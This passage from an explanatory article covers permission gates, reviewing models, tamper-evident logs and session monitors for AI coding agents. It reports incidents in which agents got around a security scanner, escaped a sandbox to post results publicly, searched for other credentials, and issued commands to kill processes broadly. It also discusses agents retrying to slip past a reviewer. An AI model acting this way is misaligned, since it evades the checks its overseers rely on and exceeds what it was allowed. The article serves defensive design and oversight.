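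In Claude Code, the user can also tell the agent that the action is allowed, and the reviewer treats this as approval. The wording has to be specific. "You can force-push" doesn't lift the block, because it doesn't name the branch the push would overwrite. Once she names the branch, the approval normally covers one action unless she says it should last longer. Some blocks stay in place whatever she writes.

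A person approves a call based on what is true at the time. The longer the call waits, the more likely it is that something has changed. For example, a programmer might approve a deployment at noon, a colleague might add an untested change at one o'clock, and the agent might resume at two. The same command would then release code the programmer has not seen.

Claude Code handles two narrow versions of this problem. If the user changes the permission mode during a review, the harness discards any verdict it wouldn't have requested under the new mode. It then asks the user or, in dontAsk mode, refuses the call. If a hook or another extension alters a call after the server has reviewed it, Claude Code can deny the altered call, because the verdict applied to different arguments.

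A more general remedy comes from ITS. If a program was interrupted while waiting for a page of memory to arrive from disk, ITS discarded the record of the wait. This was safe because the program tried to use the page again when it resumed, and either found it there or began a new wait. A harness can likewise rerun its checks on a paused call when the agent resumes. For the deployment, it would compare the code awaiting release with the code the programmer approved, and ask her again if they differed.

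A refusal can also lapse during a long session. If a user tells the agent to "wait until I review before deploying", auto mode's reviewer will block deployments until she lifts the restriction, even if the agent concludes that the review must have happened. But the reviewer finds the restriction only by rereading the conversation. If the conversation grows too long for the model, the harness compacts it into a shorter version that may omit her instruction. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for any restriction that has to hold.

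### Whether continuing gives the agent too many attempts

The main objection to letting an agent continue is that each refusal is followed by another chance to get a harmful action past the gate. A reviewing model is probabilistic, so persistence may pay. If it misses 17% of overeager actions, as auto mode did in Anthropic's small sample, an agent that must stop at the first refusal succeeds 17% of the time. An agent allowed three attempts in a row succeeds with probability

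1 − 0.83³ ≈ 43%.

The counters cap the agent's attempts, but they still leave a 43% chance that at least one succeeds, and that figure assumes that the refusals come one after another. If the agent does ordinary work between refusals, only the wider count limits it. Twenty independent attempts would have about a 98% chance of at least one success.

These figures are probably too pessimistic, because a reviewer that has recognized one forced push as unauthorized will probably recognize the next, since the user's request hasn't changed. The same correlation makes three false blocks in a row less rare than they seem. Agents also often switch to a safer action, as Codex did after more than half of refusals. The danger is greatest when an agent has followed planted instructions or is deliberately working against the gate. OpenAI monitors for attempts to game its reviewer, and Trębacz and colleagues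 give such attempts as the reason for stopping a run after repeated refusals.

Fixed rules are less prone to this weakness. A deny rule blocks an identical call every time, so repetition alone gains the agent nothing. Letting the agent continue after a refusal is therefore safest when the reviewing model handles only actions whose damage would be tolerable, and deny rules, the sandbox and limited credentials prevent the rest.

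In unattended runs in auto mode, reaching the refusal limit no longer has any effect unless the developer provides a way to ask a person. The agent can keep trying until the run ends for some other reason. This may be acceptable in a sandbox with no valuable credentials. For an agent that can change a production system, the original rule, which ended the run, was better. A developer who wants that rule back would probably have to count refusals in her own code.

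## Logging calls and decisions

A harness can count refusals only if it records them. The call log records each tool call, the gate's decision on it and the result. A programmer can read the log afterwards to find out why a ticket appeared, and a monitoring program can follow it while the agent works. A team can also use it to correct rules that require approval too often or too seldom.

### What an entry should hold

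In the earlier example, the reviewing model refused a ticket that contained internal file paths. If the agent tries again without them, a full entry for the second attempt might look like this:

```
time:        2026-10-05 14:32:07 UTC
session:     s-4821
request:     p-17, "Fix the failing login test and open a ticket for the fault"
user:        the programmer's account
agent:       coding-agent-3, with its model and version
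call:        c-119, made after call c-118 was refused
tool:        create_ticket, on the issue tracker's MCP server
arguments:   project "shop", title "Login test fails", full text of the ticket
decided by:  reviewing model, auto mode, policy version 12
decision:    allow
reason:      user asked for a ticket; text contains no internal paths
result:      succeeded, created ticket SHOP-812
```

The request number links the call to what the programmer asked for, which is the only evidence of whether she authorized it. The policy version matters because a call that looks like a mistake in December may have been correct under October's rules. The harness should log the decision before it runs the tool and add the result afterwards. If it logged the decision only after running the tool, a crash in between would leave the ticket with no record in the log.

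Commercial products usually spread this information over several records. According to Anthropic, Claude Code can export a record of each prompt, model request and tool result using OpenTelemetry, a common standard for sending logs between programs. Last9's *Claude Code*, a guide from a company that sells monitoring software, adds that permission decisions have their own record and that all the records from one user prompt share an identifier. A reader can therefore gather every record that followed from one prompt.

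Codex attaches the conversation identifier, user account, model and environment to every record (Vaughan, 2026, *Codex CLI OpenTelemetry Observability*). The field for the program's name always has the same value, so if a programmer runs several Codex agents at once, a reader has to use the conversation identifier to tell their actions apart.

A log should also distinguish a refusal from a check that failed to run. Cowork, an agent in Anthropic's desktop application, denies the call in both cases, but its exported record gives the failed check a separate value, "unavailable".

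### What system logs leave out

Companies already record what happens on their computers. Their security software notes each program that starts, each file that changes and each network connection. When the programmer's agent pushes a branch, the two kinds of log might contain the following:

| System log | Agent log |
|---|---|
| 14:35:10, `git` started under the programmer's account | The programmer had asked for a fix to the login test |
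| 14:35:11, connection opened to the team's code server | The agent requested `git push origin fix-login` |
| 14:35:12, 48 kilobytes sent | An ask rule matched, and she approved the push |

The left-hand column would look the same if an intruder had pushed the branch. OpenAI says of its own use of Codex that traditional logs mostly record what happened, leaving the security team to work out why the agent did it and what the user intended.

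Agent logs can miss what a permitted command does while it runs. If the programmer allows `npm test` and the test code opens a connection to an unknown server, the agent log contains only the permitted call and its result. Only the system log or the network proxy can show the connection. A team needs agent logs as well as system or network logs, with accurate clocks so that it can match their entries.

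Codex can export records of users' prompts, approval decisions, tool results, MCP server use, and each connection its network proxy allowed or denied. OpenAI's security team uses these records when software on an employee's computer raises an alert about Codex. A separate AI agent inspects the original request, tool calls, approvals, results and any relevant network decisions. It then gives its analysis to the security team, who decide whether Codex behaved as expected, made a harmless mistake or did something that needs escalation.

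In one case from Anthropic's incident log, an agent searched for other access tokens after an authentication error. A system log would show a program reading one credentials file after another, as credential-stealing malware does. The agent log would show that a user had asked for ordinary work, that a login had failed, and that the search began immediately afterwards. The team would still want to stop the search, but they would correct the agent's permissions instead of hunting for an intruder.

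OpenAI doesn't report how often its triage agent gets these judgments right. Tool results can contain planted text, which may expose the triage agent to the same manipulation as a reviewing model. The security team's own review is therefore an important part of the design.

### Keeping the log out of the agent's reach

A log is weak evidence about an agent that can edit it. In IT Brew's *7 tried-and-true controls for agentic AI*, Shanti Greene, head of data science at AnswerRocket, suggests that companies configure their agents or the surrounding platform to write the outputs of each stage of a task to a plain text file. A file that the agent writes itself helps with debugging, but the agent may leave something out or later overwrite the file, even by accident.

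The harness should write the log and promptly send each entry to another machine. The credential it uses there should allow it to add entries but not change or delete them, and the agent should have no access to that credential. By default, Codex keeps transcripts of its reviewer's sessions in a folder on the user's computer. This is convenient, but any program running with the user's full permissions can change them. OpenAI says companies can also collect Codex's exported records in a central security system, which is the safer place for evidence.

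Moving the log doesn't protect it from the people who run the other machine. They may have reasons to hide a mistake, so an outside auditor needs a way to detect changes. A common method uses a hash function, a calculation that turns any text into a short fingerprint. Changing a single character gives a different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to find another text that gives the same one. In a hash chain, each entry's fingerprint also depends on the one before it:

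fingerprint of entry *n* = hash(fingerprint of entry *n* − 1, contents of entry *n*)

Here are three entries, with invented fingerprints of four characters (real ones are much longer):

| Entry | Contents | Previous fingerprint | Own fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `npm test`, allowed | 0000 | a41f |
| 2 | Ticket with file paths, refused | a41f | 7c02 |
| 3 | `git push origin fix-login`, allowed | 7c02 | e93b |

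If somebody changes "refused" to "allowed" in the second entry, an auditor who recalculates its fingerprint gets 19d8, which doesn't match the stored 7c02. If the person also replaces the stored fingerprint, it no longer matches the third entry, which still contains 7c02 as the previous fingerprint. To hide the change, they have to update the third entry as well, and its fingerprint becomes 5b60.

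The chain is now consistent again, so the auditor can detect the change only by comparing 5b60 with a copy of e93b that somebody saved elsewhere. The same copy also exposes deletions from the end of the log. Without it, a log cut off after the second entry would pass every check. The harness should therefore send the latest fingerprint at regular intervals to someone who can't edit the log. Even then, the chain can't reveal actions that the harness never recorded or entries that were false when it recorded them.

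Logs that reveal tampering seem to be rare for agents. Wang and colleagues reviewed 71 works on tracing what agents do, and found that the descriptions of the tracing systems didn't establish that anyone could detect tampering. They chose the works by following citations from 15 starting points, so they may have missed systems with this protection. They consider an ordinary log adequate for debugging, where the people who produce the log also read it, but inadequate for an audit by someone else.

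### Which input led to which argument

Suppose an agent reads a web page and then sends an email to an address the user doesn't recognize. A chronological log contains both calls, but according to Wang and colleagues it may not show whether the address came from the page, the user's request or the model's own reasoning. An investigator needs this information, called provenance, to distinguish a planted instruction from a mistake by the agent.

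People can establish provenance in several ways, and the evidence differs in strength:

| Source of the link | Evidence in the example | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| The harness records it | The page was in the agent's context when it wrote the email | The page could have influenced the address |
| Someone tests it later | Without the page, the agent writes to a different address | The page probably did influence the address |
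| The agent reports it | The agent names the page as its source | The agent made this statement |

Wang and colleagues treat the agent's own report as the weakest evidence, because a model may cite a passage it didn't use or act on something it never mentions. The same applies to its written reasoning. A text match is a useful clue when the exact address appears on the page, but it fails if the agent summarized or reworded what it read.

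The strongest test is to rerun the agent from a saved point with one input removed. An investigator might run it ten times with the original context and ten times without the page, using a simulated email tool so that nothing leaves the machine. If the strange address appears in nine runs with the page and in none without it, the page was very likely the cause. One run of each would prove little, because a model can act differently on the same input.

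Wang and colleagues conclude that a team with a limited budget should record each step and keep what it needs for such reruns. Recording every token the model produces costs more and still can't show what the agent would have done without the page. A gate like ToolFence already records which tool outputs contained a value before it permits a payment, so it can capture some links as they arise.

### Watching a whole session

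A sequence of calls may be unacceptable even when each call is acceptable on its own. An agent could read customer records for a legitimate report, copy some of them into a test file, and push that file to a public repository. A rule that checks one call at a time may permit all three. The counters in Claude Code and Codex wouldn't flag the sequence either, because they count refusals and this sequence has none.

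OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that the company designed to work alone for very long periods. Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when the sandbox blocked them, but this one often kept trying. In one case, a scanner blocked its attempt to use a credential to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem. The model then found a way to continue that the scanner didn't detect. It wrote in both its reasoning and its messages to the user that it was getting around the scanner, so anyone reading the record would have understood at once.

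OpenAI paused internal access to the model and built a monitor that reads the whole session as it develops. The monitor looks for signs that the agent is bypassing a safety boundary or a restriction the user set. If it finds any, it can pause the session and alert the user. The user then examines the record and can let the work continue if the alarm was false. This is another form of deferred interruption, triggered by a suspicious sequence.

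To test the monitor and its other new safeguards, OpenAI reran the model in a small set of situations where it had previously misbehaved. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low-severity. It published no rates for misses or false alarms, so outsiders can't compare this monitor with the reviewing models that judge single calls. OpenAI also cautions that the model doesn't always take the same action when rerun.

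The severity judgments are debatable. In one of the missed cases, after many of its commands had hung, the agent issued a command that would have ended every process it was allowed to end on that machine. The command timed out and never ran. The severity rating may fairly describe the harm done, but the same command on a production server could have stopped a company's website.

OpenAI restored limited access after the tests and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks. It also said that the first version was deliberately conservative and that it was still reducing unnecessary interruptions. A monitor that reads whole sessions has far more chances to raise a false alarm than a reviewer that sees a few escalation requests.

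### Revising the rules from the log

The log also shows which rules waste people's time. OpenAI uses Codex's records to find out how often the network sandbox blocks or prompts, and where its settings need adjusting. Suppose the programmer uses Codex and looks through four weeks of her own escalation requests:

| Request | Approved | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| `npm test`, to write files in `~/scratch/shop` | 120 | 0 |
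| `npm install`, to reach the package registry | 46 | 0 |
| `python`, with various scripts | 31 | 3 |

The tests account for 120 of the 200 requests. She could write a rule that allows `npm test`, but the tests would then run outside the sandbox. The tests need only one extra folder. OpenAI's advice for Auto-review is to fix the sandbox's boundary first when too many routine actions need review, so she adds the folder to the places where the sandbox permits writing:

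```toml
sandbox_workspace_write.writable_roots = ["~/scratch/shop"]
```

She doesn't add an allowlist rule for downloads, because a rule for the registry's domain would let the agent fetch any package, and her 46 approvals were for particular ones. She doesn't add one for Python scripts either. She approved 91% of them, but a general rule would have let the agent run the three she refused.

Before she relies on the new setting, she checks it against the old log. The 120 test requests would no longer need approval, which would cut approval requests by 60%, from 200 to 80. All three refused scripts would still reach the reviewer. If any of them had skipped review, she would have had to undo the change.

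It's better to base a new rule on the worst thing it would permit than on a long run of approvals, which doesn't prove that a kind of call is safe. Even if she judged all 46 downloads correctly, a run with no bad ones would happen one time in twenty if about 6% of such downloads were bad. She may also have approved some without reading them, as Anthropic's paid testers did with most of the dangerous commands.

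OpenAI suggests asking Codex to analyse the saved review transcripts before changing a policy. This saves a lot of reading, but the agent is then proposing changes to its own limits. A person should therefore make the change and keep the old rule in case it has to be restored.

### When a log comes too late or reveals too much

A log prevents nothing unless a person or program acts on it in time. In another of OpenAI's internal tests, the model was supposed to post its results only to the company's Slack. The public benchmark it was working on told participants to submit results on GitHub, and after an hour the model found a way out of its sandbox and submitted its results to GitHub. OpenAI closed the submission quickly, but other participants had already seen it. Six later record-setting entries cite it, one of them by another company's model.

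When an agent and a person share an account, the outside service can't distinguish their actions. The harness's own log may identify which of them acted, but only for calls that went through the harness.

A full log is also a valuable target for attackers. Wang and colleagues warn that traces can contain credentials, confidential documents and personal data, and they call for limits on what a team records, who can read it and how long it is kept. Codex omits the text of users' prompts from its exported records by default, and OpenAI's published configuration includes it. This makes sense for a security team that needs to know what employees asked for, but the log then also contains everything they paste into a prompt.

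The harness can remove known passwords and tokens before it writes an entry. Removing them later would break the hash chain. One compromise is to put only a fingerprint of the sensitive text in the chain and store the text separately, so that the company can delete the text without breaking the chain. After the deletion, an auditor can still confirm that the entry existed but can no longer check what it contained. Wang and colleagues regard this conflict between privacy and verification as unsolved.

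### The EU's record-keeping duty

The EU's AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime (*Article 12*, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu). The records must help people identify risks and major unplanned changes to a system, and let its provider and users monitor how it works. The article sets detailed minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as the time of each use and the people who verified the result. It doesn't require a hash chain or any other protection against tampering.

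The duty doesn't apply yet. An amending regulation of 8 July 2026, published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, sets two dates:

- 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as software that screens job applicants
- 2 August 2028 for systems that are high-risk because they belong to a product under EU safety law, such as a medical device

An agent that fixes tests would normally fall into neither group, but one that ranks job applicants would probably fall into one of them. The company that provides such a system must keep the logs it controls for at least six months, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. The European Commission's *Article 26* gives the same minimum for organizations that use such a system. Other laws, particularly those on personal data, can change the period.

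Systems on the market before these dates are exempt unless their design later changes significantly. But if public authorities are meant to use them, their providers and users must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

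## Whether gating stalls legitimate work

A permission gate can hold up legitimate work in four ways. The agent may have to wait while a person answers a prompt. The gate may refuse a call that it should have allowed. The limits may make a task impossible. And somebody has to write the rules and keep them up to date. Reducing one of these problems often makes another worse. For example, a rule can spare the agent a wait, but a programmer has to take the time to write it.

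### Waiting for an answer

The time an agent spends waiting for people is

waiting time = calls × share that wait for a person × mean wait.

Trębacz and colleagues published a snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions that supplies the first two quantities:

| What happened | Actions |
|---|---|
| Ran inside the sandbox | 9,280 |
| Went to the reviewing model, which approved them | 713 |
| Refused, and the agent continued by a safer route | 4 |
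| Refused, and the agent stopped to ask the user | 3 |

With manual approval, all 720 actions outside the sandbox would have interrupted the user. The snapshot doesn't include how long users take to answer, so suppose the mean wait is two minutes. The agents would then wait

10,000 × 0.072 × 2 minutes = 1,440 minutes, or 24 hours.

With the reviewing model, only three actions wait for a person, which takes six minutes.

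The totals depend on the two-minute figure, which is an assumption. *TraceLab* (2026), an analysis of 4,265 Claude Code and Codex sessions, provides a rough check. The median gap before a user's next message was 1.4 minutes, but the mean was 46.7 minutes because some users stayed away for hours. These gaps aren't approval waits, since the user may be planning the next request or may have gone home. But approval waits probably follow a similar pattern, with many quick answers and a few very slow ones, and the formula requires the mean wait rather than the median.

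| Mean wait | 720 prompts | 3 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 2 hours | 30 seconds |
| 2 minutes | 24 hours | 6 minutes |
| 46.7 minutes | 560 hours | 2 hours 20 minutes |

The reviewing model cuts the number of prompts by a factor of 240 in every row, which is consistent with OpenAI's statement that sessions stop for approval roughly 200 times less often. But each review takes time. If each took five seconds, 720 reviews would add an hour, ten times the delay from the three prompts at two minutes each. Trębacz and colleagues say they monitor this delay but give no figure.

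The 24 hours are time the agents spend waiting. A programmer who spent ten seconds reading each of the 720 prompts would lose two hours, and she could do other work while an agent waited.

OpenAI calls the snapshot illustrative and warns that the ratios depend on the work, the environment and the sandbox's settings. The data come from its own staff, whose settings may be unusually convenient. For instance, the configuration in OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* automatically adds known development folders to the places where the sandbox permits writing. A new user would probably need approval for more than 7.2% of actions. But the 24 hours are an estimate of the time strict manual approval would take, and few people would answer 720 prompts without writing a rule or turning the prompts off.

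### False blocks, impossible tasks and rule-writing

A false block causes little delay if the agent may continue. Anthropic says it adds a single retry. In the *TraceLab* sessions, the model took an average of 11.5 seconds per step to generate and the tools took 16.8 seconds to run, so one more step takes about half a minute. At four false blocks per 1,000 legitimate calls, auto mode would add about two minutes to those 1,000 calls.

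This estimate assumes that the agent finds another way. If every route to the goal is blocked by the same limit, the task is impossible and the waiting formula no longer applies. Iyer and Suresh Babu propose measuring this with an over-block rate, the share of tasks requiring authorization that fail because the agent never saw a tool it legitimately needed and could have received permission to use. They calculated it only for their own simulated benchmark. On AgentDojo, policies fitted to the task lowered completion by about 2 to 26 percentage points, depending on the design.

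Tasks that the gate makes impossible are hard to count in daily use. A log contains the calls that the gate refused, but not the tasks that a programmer never gave the agent because she expected it to get stuck.

How much work it takes to write rules depends on the kind of gate. Anthropic describes its sandbox as safe but high-maintenance, because someone must configure each new capability and anything that needs the network or the host machine breaks the isolation. Turning off the checks requires no maintenance but gives no protection.

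A rule is worth writing if it saves more time than it takes to write. The programmer who reviewed four weeks of escalation requests found 120 for the same test command. If adding the missing folder took her ten minutes and each prompt kept the agent waiting for two minutes, the change would save four hours of waiting every four weeks. For a command that the agent runs once a year, it would take five years to save the ten minutes she spent.

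People may also write rules that spare them few prompts. The participants in Yan's study who wrote standing rules mostly chose "ask", so the prompts came back later. Another group wrote no rules, and a model screened the assistant's 18 actions instead. It let eight through and referred ten to the participants, including three that the task required.

### What the default limits in Codex give up

A sandbox's default settings determine how often the agent has to ask for permission. Wiesen's *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* describes how OpenAI chose the defaults for Codex. Each default either gives up some protection to keep ordinary work going or makes some work harder to gain protection.

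| | Default in Codex | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Reading files | Almost anywhere on the machine | The agent can read private files that it doesn't need |
| Writing files | The project folder, except a few protected directories | Other folders need approval |
| Network | Off | Downloads and pushes need approval |

Read access is broad because development tools depend on files all over the machine. When OpenAI's engineers decided to run the agent's commands under a separate Windows account, they had to give that account read access to the user's profile, the Windows folder and the folders that hold installed programs. By default, one Windows user can't read another's profile folder, so even simple file reads would often have failed without this access.

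Broad read access is easier to accept while the network is off, because a program in the sandbox might find a private key but can't send it anywhere. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) likewise says that Claude Code's sandbox must limit both files and connections to be effective. Turning on the network in Codex therefore makes its default read access riskier.

Wiesen's team wanted to prevent damaging writes without making the agent ask for approval constantly. The agent can edit files in the project folder freely, but the sandbox protects the directories that hold Codex's settings and the project's Git history. The agent needs approval to commit because Git writes commits to the protected history.

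The team rejected two sandboxes that Windows already offered, partly because they would have stopped too much work. AppContainer suits apps whose needs are known in advance, whereas a coding agent may start any shell, package manager or build tool. Windows Sandbox gives each session a fresh desktop and discards it afterwards, but the agent needs the user's real files and tools.

Turning the network off is the most obvious way gating stalls legitimate work, because package installers and Git's connections to a server fail until the user approves them. The first Windows version blocked only programs that followed certain settings, and many legitimate programs didn't. The current version uses the Windows firewall, which is much stronger but needs administrator rights at setup. An employee with a company laptop may not have those rights.

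OpenAI has reduced this delay without opening the network completely. *Running Codex Safely* (Vaughan, 2026) describes two phases in Codex's cloud version. A setup phase installs the project's dependencies with network access, and the agent then works offline by default. This covers the libraries a project already lists, but if the agent discovers halfway through that it needs another one, as in the failing-test example, it still has to ask. OpenAI gave the cloud agent optional internet access in June 2025 and left it off by default. *Codex agent internet access* (Willison, 2025) quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, referring to "complex tradeoffs" in the announcement.

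A sandbox lets the harness run commands without prompting when the operating system already confines them. In its 2025 article, Anthropic reports that sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84% in internal use. It doesn't give the number of users or sessions, the period or the method, or say whether the agents completed as many tasks as before. Claude Code also prompted for most commands and edits at the time, so a team with a good allowlist would probably see a smaller reduction.

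### Whether friction makes people less safe

Trębacz and colleagues argue that approval prompts damage security as well as productivity. Some frustrated users, they say, switch to Full Access, a mode in which the environment enforces no rules, while others write overly broad rules or approve commands they don't understand. If enough people react this way, a strict gate protects a company less than a milder one that people keep turned on.

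The argument depends on how many users switch, and Trębacz and colleagues give no number for Full Access. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive sessions start in bypassPermissions mode, and that 62% of users have at some point either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. The 62% combines two very different choices, since a saved rule for `npm test` leaves the rest of the gate in place.

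Anthropic's figures on allow rules are stronger evidence. On the most natural reading, 5% of active users of the command-line program had allowed every shell command, and another 43% had allowed a whole interpreter such as Python, which permits nearly as much. Almost half of these users had therefore removed most of the protection that prompts for shell commands give.

It is harder to show that friction was the reason. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, one of 18 interviewed practitioners complained of having to click something "every 10 seconds" and sometimes went straight to bypassing permissions. Anthropic says that Gusto, a payroll company, adopted auto mode because permission fatigue was pushing its engineers towards turning off the checks. These accounts support OpenAI's explanation, but users may also bypass the prompts because they work on a disposable machine where little can go wrong. And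 22.4% of the 107 practitioners who answered the paper's survey questions on permissions refuse to give blanket permission and prefer to be asked each time.

Codex on Windows could have provided a better test. Wiesen writes that before Codex had a sandbox there, users had to choose between approving nearly every command and giving the agent Full Access. If many of them stopped using Full Access once the sandbox arrived, they had probably chosen it to avoid frequent approvals. Wiesen gives no figures from before or after the change.

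Even if OpenAI is right about the switching, the evidence favours moving the limits so that routine work fits inside them, rather than loosening them. A rule that allows every Python command and a sandbox can both remove most of a programmer's prompts. The rule lets a faulty script delete her files or contact any server, while the sandbox lets the script run without a prompt but stops it from writing outside the project or reaching an unapproved domain.

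OpenAI's own practice is consistent with this. Its configuration for staff allows routine work but requires Codex to run inside a sandbox, so employees can't avoid the prompts by choosing Full Access.

Developers seem to want this too. In the survey for *Let the Agent Do It?*, 82.2% said they were more likely to grant a permission in an isolated environment, and 81.3% said the same when access had clear bounds. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents on what would make them grant more autonomy. In more than half of the responses, users asked for agents whose actions are bounded, observable or reversible.

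Fewer prompts may not make people read the remaining ones more carefully. Developers who give their agents more freedom get fewer requests, but Wu and colleagues found that they tended to review actions less closely. The study compared the autonomy that developers granted in 11 kinds of work with how often they approved seven kinds of action without close review. In 48 of the 77 combinations, more autonomy went with less careful approval, and in none did developers who granted more autonomy report significantly closer review. These are correlations between self-reports, and trusting people may be more relaxed about everything. Still, a team that cuts its prompts by 84% shouldn't assume that people will review the other 16% properly.

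### When the delay is the purpose

For some actions, people want the agent to stop. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 65% of respondents wanted an agent to check in before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code. In the survey for *Let the Agent Do It?*, 69.2% of respondents were less willing than usual to let an agent delete files, and 23.4% would never allow it. One interviewee asks the agent why it wants to delete something and, if the reason is good, prefers to delete it by hand.

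A simple comparison shows when a prompt is worth the wait. Let *p* be the chance that a requested action is harmful, *r* the chance that the person notices, *L* the time needed to repair the damage, and *c* the time lost by asking. The prompt saves time on average if

*p* × *r* × *L* > *c*.

Suppose one deletion request in 1,000 is a mistake, and recovering the data takes 200 hours of work. If the programmer catches half of the mistakes, each prompt saves an average of 0.001 × 0.5 × 200 hours, or six minutes, which is longer than the two-minute wait. If she catches only 13.6%, like Anthropic's paid testers, each prompt saves about 1.6 minutes and isn't worth the wait. The numbers are invented, and an hour of an agent's waiting usually matters less than an hour of a person's repair work, so the comparison somewhat understates the value of prompts. When nobody can repair the damage, *L* is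 so large that almost any wait is justified. But if nobody reads the prompt, *r* is close to zero and the delay achieves almost nothing.

The comparison also suggests making the damage easier to repair as an alternative. The interviewee who distrusts deletions also relies on backups and version control. If restoring a deleted folder takes two minutes, there is little reason to stop the agent before it deletes one.

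A reviewing model can sometimes prevent damage without making anyone wait. Anthropic describes a long session in which its agent tried to shut down processes across about 2,000 pods, the units a cluster uses to run programs. The agent had also queued deletions that would have stopped training jobs on hundreds of processors. Auto mode flagged the commands before they ran. For the people running those jobs, a few minutes' delay would have been trivial compared with having them stopped.

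Both companies have kept some stops regardless of how much friction they cause. In Anthropic's auto mode, the reviewer is designed never to approve certain actions, such as sending code or secrets to an outside party. A user who wants to take such an action has to leave auto mode or run the command herself. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex always requires approval for a call to an outside tool whose description marks it as destructive, even if the description also marks it as read-only. This depends on the tool's author labelling it honestly. With Auto-review on, the reviewing model can give the approval, so the stop may last only seconds.

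A well-timed stop can even save time. Wu and colleagues' respondents intervened most often because an agent had misunderstood the task or headed in the wrong direction (65%), and 57% wanted agents to pause when instructions are ambiguous. An agent that waits two minutes for an answer may avoid an hour of work that somebody would have to undo. But permission gates mostly aren't designed to catch misunderstandings. A gate may stop an agent because a command needs the network, but let it spend an hour editing the wrong files in the project folder.

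### What anyone has measured

There are few independent measurements of how much permission gating delays work. No published experiment appears to have given comparable developers the same tasks with and without a gate, then counted the hours lost and the tasks abandoned.

*TraceLab* comes closest to field data on how long gating delays work. Users were away between requests for 92.3% of the time that sessions were open, but this had little to do with permissions, because approvals happen during a request. *TraceLab* also calculates the overhead around each Codex tool call, which combines approval time with scheduling, shell startup and other delays.

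The tool timings still give a rough upper limit on how often approvals caused long waits. About 70% of the Claude Code calls finished in under a second, too fast for a person to have read a prompt, and only 4.9% took longer than a minute. If the recorded times include approvals, at most one call in twenty waited more than a minute for approval, and the true share must be lower because some of those calls ran slow programs. These figures don't establish that gates cause little delay, because the 4.9% of calls made up 92% of total tool time, and users who had turned off their prompts would also have had fast calls.

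Surveys measure perceived effort, not delays. In Wu and colleagues' sample, 83% said agents had reduced their workload, yet 63% rated at least five of ten supervision activities as very or extremely demanding. The three most often rated that way were reviewing unfamiliar code, tracking changes and dealing with uncertainty about whether the output was correct. None of these involves answering permission prompts, so a perfect gate would leave much of the burden in place. People also misjudge their own speed. Wu and colleagues cite an experiment in which experienced open-source developers believed AI tools had made them faster, although they took 19% longer with them.

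The only direct claim about output comes from a vendor, Anthropic, which says that among its Team and Enterprise customers, users of auto mode ship about 25% more pull requests. Those users chose auto mode and may have been more active to begin with, and more pull requests don't necessarily mean more finished work. Auto mode is also a gate, so even if it caused the whole increase, the figure would show only that one kind of gate delays people less than another, not how much faster they would work without one.

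Companies could measure much of this themselves. A harness can record when each prompt appears and when someone answers it, which gives the mean wait. To measure how gating affects abandoned tasks and total output, a company would have to assign teams to different settings at random, because developers who choose their own settings also differ in how they work.
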